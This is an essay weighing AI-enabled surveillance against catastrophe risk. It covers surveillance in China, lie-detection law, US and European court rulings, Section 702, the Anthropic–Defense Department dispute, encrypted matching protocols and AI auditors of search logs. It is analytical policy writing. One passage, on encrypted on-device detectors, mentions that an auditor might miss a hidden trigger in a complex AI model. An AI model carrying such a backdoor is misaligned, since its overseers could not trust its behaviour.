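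A small change in a regime's yearly chance of falling can greatly change how long it lasts. If the chance is 5 per cent a year, the regime has about an 8 per cent chance of surviving for 50 years. If surveillance and loyalty tests reduced the yearly chance of falling to 0.1 per cent, the regime would have a 95 per cent chance of surviving for 50 years and a 37 per cent chance of surviving for a thousand.

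Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if it falls to one. These are one man's guesses, but they bear directly on Bostrom's proposal, which depends on a strong global authority.

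A well-intentioned government that built the system would hand over the controls when it lost an election, and a later government could abuse them. Bostrom calls this risk "turnkey totalitarianism". If a government willing to abuse the system has a 1 per cent chance of taking power each year, the chance that one does so within 50 years is about 40 per cent. That government would use the system to stay in power, so the change might be permanent.

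East Germany, the obvious counterexample, had one of the densest networks of informers in history, yet it collapsed within a few months in 1989. The Stasi knew that people were unhappy. But the economy was failing, the Soviet Union would not send troops to save the regime, and East Germany's leaders did not order a massacre when huge crowds filled the streets. A ruler needs people who will act on what surveillance reveals. A government with machines that could make arrests or shoot would depend less on those people's consent, and might then lack only information.

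### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) provide evidence from China, a present-day autocracy. They matched 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats there between 2014 and 2020 with local governments' purchases of facial-recognition AI. One police contract, from Heilongjiang province in 2018, called for a system covering at least 30 million people.

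After unrest, local security agencies bought more of this technology. One standard deviation more unrest in a prefecture (a large administrative area) was followed by about 0.2 standard deviations more purchases in the next quarter. To check whether the unrest was the cause, the economists also looked only at unrest predicted by local weather and by whether protests were happening elsewhere that day. This gave a larger estimated effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras. Agencies that acquired more AI later hired fewer police officers and shifted towards skilled desk jobs.

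It is harder to tell whether the technology worked, because governments buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues again used the weather, and found that conditions that usually bring people out to protest led to less unrest in prefectures where the police had already acquired more AI. AI purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, which suggests that the difference was not just due to some places being richer or more modern.

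The purchases also helped the companies that made the technology. Within two years of a contract that followed local unrest, a firm was producing about 49 per cent more software, including products for ordinary customers. It also became three times as likely to start exporting. Repression in one country may therefore improve surveillance tools and make them easier to buy in other countries.

The study shows that officials who fear unrest turn to surveillance, and that it probably helps them suppress protest, so the argument about lasting despotism is more than speculation. But the study does not show that AI keeps the Chinese Communist Party in power, and it expressly denies that China's stability so far rests mainly on the technology. Local protests are very different from a coup or a revolution. The study also counts unrest from news reports, which may miss some events, although it finds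 similar patterns for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest.

### Turning the tools on the rulers

Supporters of better detection can reply that it works on rulers too. An anti-corruption agency could ask every minister once a year whether he had taken a bribe. Soldiers could prove that a general had given an illegal order. Before an election, candidates could take a public test on whether they intended to leave office if they lost the next one. A coup against a democracy also needs conspirators, and the same methods would help find them.

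Lie tests could also protect a surveillance system from the people who run it. Suppose the system has 1,000 staff, and using it to track the opposition would require the help of 20 of them. If an independent body gave a reliable lie test to 100 randomly chosen staff each year, it would have about an 88 per cent chance of testing at least one of the 20. The people giving the illegal orders would know this, which might deter them.

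This reply is strong if someone can make leaders take the test and can act on the result. A president who controls the examiners can exempt himself or have them ask different questions. Ordinary secrecy, by contrast, protects people without anyone's permission. A journalist who meets a source in a park doesn't have to rely on the government to follow its own rules.

Detection tends to protect whoever already holds power, whether they are good or bad, so it is much more dangerous in a country where only the subjects have to submit to it than in one where the leaders do too. But even a sincere democrat who passes every test can change his mind in office. Loyalty tests have the same weakness for a dictator. When Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985, he could probably have said truthfully that he believed in socialism and wanted to preserve the Soviet Union, but his reforms helped to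 end it.

### Weighing destruction against despotism

A surveillance system might reduce the chance of mass destruction and raise the chance of permanent despotism. Call the first change *a* and the second *b*, and let *D* and *T* stand for how bad destruction and tyranny would be. Leaving aside money and everyday losses of privacy, the system is worth having if

*a* × *D* > *b* × *T*

Suppose the system lowers the chance of destruction from 5 to 2 per cent and raises the chance of despotism from 1 to 3 per cent. Then *a* is 3 percentage points and *b* is 2, and the system is worth having unless despotism is more than one and a half times as bad as destruction. If the system lowers the chance of destruction only to 4 per cent, destruction would have to be more than twice as bad as despotism to justify it. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the formula shows that it matters how much the system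 would change each risk, not just which catastrophe is more likely.

It is also unclear which outcome is worse. Most people would survive an event that only just met Bostrom's definition of devastation, and they could rebuild and perhaps live in freedom. A thousand-year despotism might kill fewer people in any one decade, and many of its subjects might have lives they were glad to live, as many East Germans did. But it would affect dozens of generations, and nobody could correct its mistakes. If the destruction was total, nobody would survive to rebuild. Caplan thought even extinction might be better than unending totalitarianism, though many people would surely disagree.

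The two dangers are also connected. Frightened survivors of an attack might accept a dictator, so preventing attacks also protects freedom. But a dictator could also cause mass death. Tens of millions of Chinese people starved after 1958, partly because officials were too afraid of Mao to report how little grain there was. Better lie detection might have helped him learn of the shortage, but it would also have helped him find the officials who disagreed with his policies.

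Methods of detection differ greatly in how well they protect against catastrophe and how much power they give a ruler. Accounting for plutonium makes a catastrophe less likely and reveals almost nothing about who opposes the ruler. Screening DNA orders is nearly as safe, because dissidents have little use for synthetic pathogens. Recording every conversation might stop more plots, but it would also give a ruler most of what he needs to destroy an opposition. Asking soldiers whether they love their leader would give him even more power over them and do almost nothing to stop someone acting alone with a pathogen.

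## Rules and safeguards for watching and testing people

Rules can limit how much power a detection system gives a ruler by restricting who may look, for what purpose and for how long. Human rights lawyers usually judge surveillance by some version of these tests:

- Legality: a published law authorizes the surveillance clearly enough for people to know when it might affect them.
- Necessity: no less intrusive method would achieve the purpose.
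- Proportionality: the benefit is large enough to justify the harm to everyone affected.
- Independent authorization: somebody outside the agency, usually a judge, approves the surveillance first.
- Limits on purpose and retention: officials use the data only for the stated purpose and delete it on a fixed schedule.
- Remedy: people whom officials have wronged can find out, complain to an independent body and have the wrong put right.

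### Scanning every private message

Suppose a government wants AI to scan all private messages for signs of a plot to kill thousands of people. It could satisfy the legality test by passing a law, but the law would have to specify what the AI looks for. Publishing the full details would help plotters avoid detection. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the category of crime and let an independent body inspect the software.

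The proposal fails the necessity test now, because governments can monitor scarce materials and expert help without reading everyone's messages. That might change if somebody discovered a weapon like Bostrom's easy nukes. Even then, the government would have to show that scanning worked against plotters who knew about it and could meet in person.

Proportionality depends heavily on the number of false alarms. If 100 million adults each send 40 messages a day, the AI scans 4 billion. Even an error rate of one in a million, which would be very low, would expose 4,000 innocent messages a day to officials. That might be justified to prevent a likely catastrophe, but not to prevent one that narrower measures would stop.

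A judge could approve the programme as a whole without considering any particular person. The law could instead require a warrant before an official reads a flagged message. If judges spent 15 minutes on each of the 4,000 messages flagged each day, the work would take 1,000 hours a day, or 125 judges working eight-hour days. In practice, they would probably approve most requests after a glance.

The system could delete unflagged messages immediately and innocent flagged ones after 30 days, which would leave about 120,000 innocent messages on file at any time. Limiting what officials may use the messages for is harder. If an official looking for a mass murderer reads about a plan to murder one person, hardly anybody would want him to ignore it. But once the law allows that exception, people will ask for exceptions for other crimes, such as rape, kidnapping and drug dealing.

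Most people would never learn that an official had read their messages, so they would find it hard to seek a remedy. The government could tell them after closing the case. Britain has a tribunal that hears complaints from people who cannot prove that anyone watched them, and a scanning law would need something similar.

A warrant to read one named suspect's messages can pass all six tests. Scanning everyone's messages would pass only if the danger were much greater and the alternatives much worse than they are now.

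### Phones, messages and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches and usually requires police to get a warrant before a search. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court applied this protection to records of which mobile phone masts a suspect's phone had used. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), it extended the protection to the more precise location records that Google kept.

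In 2019, after a robbery at a credit union in Virginia, police obtained a "geofence" warrant for data about every phone within 150 metres. Google first supplied anonymous data covering an hour. Officers narrowed the list in two steps, and Google then named three users, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that obtaining data for such a short period wasn't a search and that Chatrie had voluntarily shared his data with Google. The court rejected both arguments.

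The justices voted 6–3, according to *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data* (Fritze, 2026). They left lower courts to decide whether this particular warrant was specific enough. Chatrie's lawyers had warned that police could draw the same circle around a church, a political rally or a gun shop.

The court compared location records to emails and documents, which people expect to keep private even when a company stores them. A law that ordered companies to scan everyone's messages would therefore probably be unconstitutional. The government's best reply might be *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), where the court held that using a dog to sniff a car for drugs during a traffic stop was not a search, because the dog could reveal only contraband. That comparison would roughly fit a perfect scanner, but not one that exposed 4,000 innocent messages a day.

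In *A Mental Trespass?*, Sen, Haut and colleagues (2021) point out that the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government and people working on its behalf. It generally doesn't apply to a company that chooses to scan its own customers' conversations, as OpenAI does.

### Section 702 after its expiry

Section 702, the law that lets American agencies collect the messages of chosen foreigners abroad, lapsed on June 12, 2026. A special court approves the programme for a year at a time, and collection has continued under its latest approval. That approval runs until March 17, 2027, according to Banner and Backbone's newsletter article *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports that companies still have to hand over data and risk fines of $250,000 a day if they refuse.

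Congress disagrees mainly about whether officials should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' messages. Officials say a warrant is legally unnecessary and would be too cumbersome, according to AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). In April the House voted 235–191 to extend the law to 2029. Its bill would have required FBI lawyers to approve searches for Americans and introduced criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the rules. The Senate voted 47–52 against considering it.

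In early December Congress was still arguing over whether to put a renewal of Section 702 into the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Opponents fear this would prevent a separate vote on the warrant. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, urged Republicans to renew the law before Democrats take control of Congress in January, according to Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026).

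Section 702 has a published legal basis, but its independent authorization is weak. A court approves the rules for a year, while officials choose the individual targets and can search the collected data for Americans' communications without asking a judge.

### Bulk interception in Europe

In bulk interception, an agency collects large flows of communications and searches them later. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021) that this does not automatically violate the right to private life. But the court required states to have safeguards at every stage, including independent approval at the start, supervision during the operation and a review afterwards.

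Britain's old system failed because a government minister, rather than an independent body, approved the warrants. Warrant applications also did not describe the categories of search terms that analysts would use, and analysts did not need prior internal approval for terms linked to a particular person. The court also found fault with Sweden's system on the same day, partly because people had no effective way to have their cases reviewed.

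The European Union's Court of Justice has been stricter. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it allowed governments to order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data only during a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The order must have a time limit, and a court or another independent body must be able to review it. In *Schrems* (2015), the court said that giving authorities general access to the content of messages violates the essence of the right to privacy. If scanning everyone's messages counts as general access, a government could not justify it by pointing to a large benefit.

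In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a Russian requirement that Telegram help decrypt messages, because weakening the encryption for a few suspects would have weakened it for every user.

### Who may demand a lie test

By the 1980s more than two million Americans a year were taking polygraph tests, according to Sen and colleagues. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bans most private employers from requiring or suggesting a lie test, but makes an exception for investigations of losses such as theft. If a vial disappeared from a private laboratory, the owner could ask a technician to take a polygraph test, provided the technician had access to the vial and there were reasonable grounds to suspect him. The owner could not fire him over the result without other evidence.

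The act does not apply to federal, state or local governments as employers, so spy agencies can keep screening their staff with lie detectors despite the many false alarms. The company No Lie MRI has argued that the act does not cover its brain scans. That seems doubtful, because the act's definition of a lie detector includes any "similar device" used to give an opinion about someone's honesty.

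It is less clear whether American police could force a suspect to take a test. The Fifth Amendment protects people from being forced to testify against themselves, but courts allow police to take fingerprints and blood. Sen and colleagues think a court would probably allow AI lie detection too. However, the Supreme Court suggested in passing in *Schmerber v. California* (1966) that forced lie tests might count as testimony. India's Supreme Court ruled in *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* (2010) that police may not force anyone to take a polygraph or a brain-based test.

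Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act of 2024 has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The act does not ban AI polygraphs for police and border guards, but classifies them as "high-risk", so they need human oversight, record-keeping and checks on accuracy. Those duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay that could last until December 2027. The act also exempts systems used only for national security, the purpose for which a government that feared a catastrophe would be most likely to use them.

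A few places have passed laws about brain data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company that sells brain-sensing headsets, to delete a former senator's data. Colorado and California added neural data to their consumer privacy laws in 2024, but those laws apply to businesses, not the police.

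Sen and colleagues propose a rule that would apply to any device. They distinguish "truth metering", which tests whether people believe what they say, from "thought exposing", which tries to reveal what they have not said. They would ban thought exposing without consent but allow some uses of truth metering.

### A contract in place of a law

A supplier can try to fill gaps in the law with a contract. In the autumn of 2025, the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

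In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, set out the company's position. He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but argued that the law had not kept up with AI. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

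According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the department replied that it had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which it said was illegal. It objected to a private company controlling how the military uses a tool it depends on. Thayer (2026) defended this view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that commanders face uncertainty if a supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

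The dispute over Anthropic's clause mattered because "mass surveillance" has no agreed meaning and some of what Amodei described appears to be legal. *Chatrie* does not clearly change this, since it concerned data that police had demanded from Google rather than bought. If all such surveillance were clearly illegal, the clause would have added few restrictions on the department. But the department also reasonably worried that a vague clause could cause arguments during an operation.

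On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" and barred military contractors from doing business with it. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, although the Defense Department was free to choose another supplier.

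On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a separate order that excludes Anthropic from the department's contracts. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that both rulings can stand because they rest on different laws. The law in Judge Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the appeals case covers risks from "any person". The appeals court also concluded that the order was a response to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its public statements.

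On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

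Even if Anthropic wins, its clause would be a weak safeguard. Judge Lin notes in her order that the company has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see how the department uses Claude. The department can also turn to a supplier that doesn't ask for such a clause. *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), from the digital rights group EFF, argues that Congress should protect privacy by law instead of leaving it to negotiations between officials and a company. That is right, but until Congress acts, a contract may still be better than no limit.

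### Searches that reveal only matches

Some safeguards work through software, so officials cannot easily ignore them. They are forms of structured transparency, which treaty inspectors could use to answer one question without seeing anything else.

In 2010 the FBI was looking for a pair of bank robbers known as the High Country Bandits. Agents collected more than 150,000 phone numbers from masts near four of the banks and found one phone that had been near three of them. Aaron Segal, Joan Feigenbaum and Bryan Ford showed in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (2016) how investigators could find such a phone without seeing the other numbers:

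1. Phone companies encrypt their lists so that no single agency can read them.
2. Several independent bodies, such as the police, a court and a legislative committee, each scramble every number with a secret key and shuffle the lists.
3. They compare the scrambled lists. The same phone has the same code on every list, so they can see which codes match.
4. If there are only a few matches, all the bodies use their keys to unscramble those numbers. If there are too many, any one of them can refuse.

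The scrambling works because the order of the keys doesn't matter. Suppose the police turn a phone number *x* into *x*³ and the court raises the result to the seventh power. They get *x*²¹, and would get the same code if the court went first. A real system uses very large secret powers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime number, which makes the scrambling extremely hard to reverse. In the researchers' experiments, a search of 150,000 encrypted records took less than ten minutes.

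This prevents the police from browsing the lists on their own, but it can still expose innocent people. If three lists each contained a random 1 per cent of a region's 5 million phones, about five phones would appear on all three by chance. Delivery drivers' phones would appear on all three more often than chance predicts.

*Safe crime detection* (2017) by Andrew Trask, also on the EA Forum's reading list, describes how police could scan people's messages without seeing them. The police train a detector, encrypt it and send it to everyone's device. The device runs the detector on its messages and returns an encrypted result that only the police can read. The owner never sees what the detector looks for. Trask demonstrated the idea with a simple spam detector.

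Suppose the detector gives "explosive" 5 points, "subway" 4 and "novel" −6, and flags any message that scores at least 8. A message with the first two words scores 9 and is flagged, but adding "novel" lowers the score to 3. Some kinds of encryption let a device add encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so the device can calculate the score without revealing the points to its owner.

Trask's design would greatly reduce what the police learn about innocent people, but it would not stop false alarms. A skilled plotter could alter his own device so that it always returned a low score. Owners cannot read the detector, so they can't tell whether it flags bombers or trade unionists. An independent auditor could inspect each detector and sign it electronically, and devices could reject unsigned ones. But the auditor might miss a hidden trigger in a complicated AI model.

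### Watching the watchers

Officials are less likely to misuse a system if it records every search. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it, so a later edit creates a mismatch. An official could try to hide an edit by recalculating the later fingerprints, but outsiders who had saved a recent one would notice the difference.

Audits based on search logs miss any search that was not logged. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary, describes an undisclosed court ruling about Section 702. According to press reports, the court criticized agencies for using filter tools to pick out Americans' communications without logging this as a search. Audits and the annual count missed these searches, so the large recorded fall in FBI searches for Americans may overstate the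 real one. A better design would have the database log each search automatically before releasing any data.

An AI could then read the log and compare each search with the reason the official gave. Suppose officials make 10,000 searches a year, 100 of them improper, and the AI flags 90 per cent of the improper ones and 5 per cent of the rest. It would flag 90 improper searches and 495 proper ones. Only about 15 per cent of the flagged searches would be improper, but human auditors could easily check all 585. An unnecessary audit also harms an official much less than an unnecessary police raid harms a citizen.

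An AI that oversees surveillance would need somebody to report to. According to Mother Jones, the FBI last year closed an office that monitored abuses of Section 702, and a government could switch off an AI overseer even more easily. The overseer could send its alarms directly to a court and to opposition legislators, and stop releasing data if it lost contact with them. It should also use a different model from the one doing the surveillance, to avoid making the same mistakes.

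None of these safeguards would stop a lawful authority from changing what the system searches for. Suppose a legislature adds "organizing an illegal protest" to the list. The auditor signs the new detector, the police see only matches, the log is complete and the AI overseer finds that every search had a lawful purpose. The system would then help imprison protesters while working as designed. A constitution could require a two-thirds vote for any addition to the list, or the opposition could choose a body to hold one of the secret keys. These measures would slow a bad government, but one that controlled the courts and the legislature could remove them.

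### Whether safeguards last

Critics of surveillance argue that even careful limits erode, because purposes widen, emergency powers become permanent and people get used to being watched. Section 702 is a good test of this argument because it has existed in some form for about 25 years.

When Congress renewed the law in 2024, it explicitly added international drug trafficking to the kinds of intelligence that agencies could collect and allowed them to use the data to vet foreigners who want to travel to the United States. AP reports that FBI analysts improperly searched for information about Americans in connection with the 2020 racial justice protests and the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol. According to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*, more than two dozen advocacy groups say that the abuses also affected 19,000 donors to a congressional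 campaign.

The programme also continued after the emergency that led to it. It grew out of secret surveillance that President George W. Bush authorized after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Congress gave it a legal basis in 2008 through a law with an expiry date, and renewed that law in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The law has since lapsed, but the director of national intelligence has testified that the number of foreign communications collected has not fallen substantially.

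The evidence that people get used to surveillance is more mixed. American courts protect expectations of privacy that society considers reasonable, so the protection could shrink as people come to expect cameras and tracking everywhere. But in *Chatrie* the Supreme Court refused to treat the use of an ordinary phone service as consent to police searches. Congress has renewed Section 702 three times but has so far failed to renew it this year, partly because members of both parties want stronger privacy rules.

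So safeguards can get stronger as well as weaker, but strengthening these took years of scandals and court cases. Critics of a system that detected dissidents as well as plotters might not have that long. The expiry date in Section 702 was supposed to force Congress to reconsider, but supporters felt little pressure because collection continued without a vote. If a legislature ever allowed the scanning of private messages, the law should require the scanning itself to stop on the expiry date.
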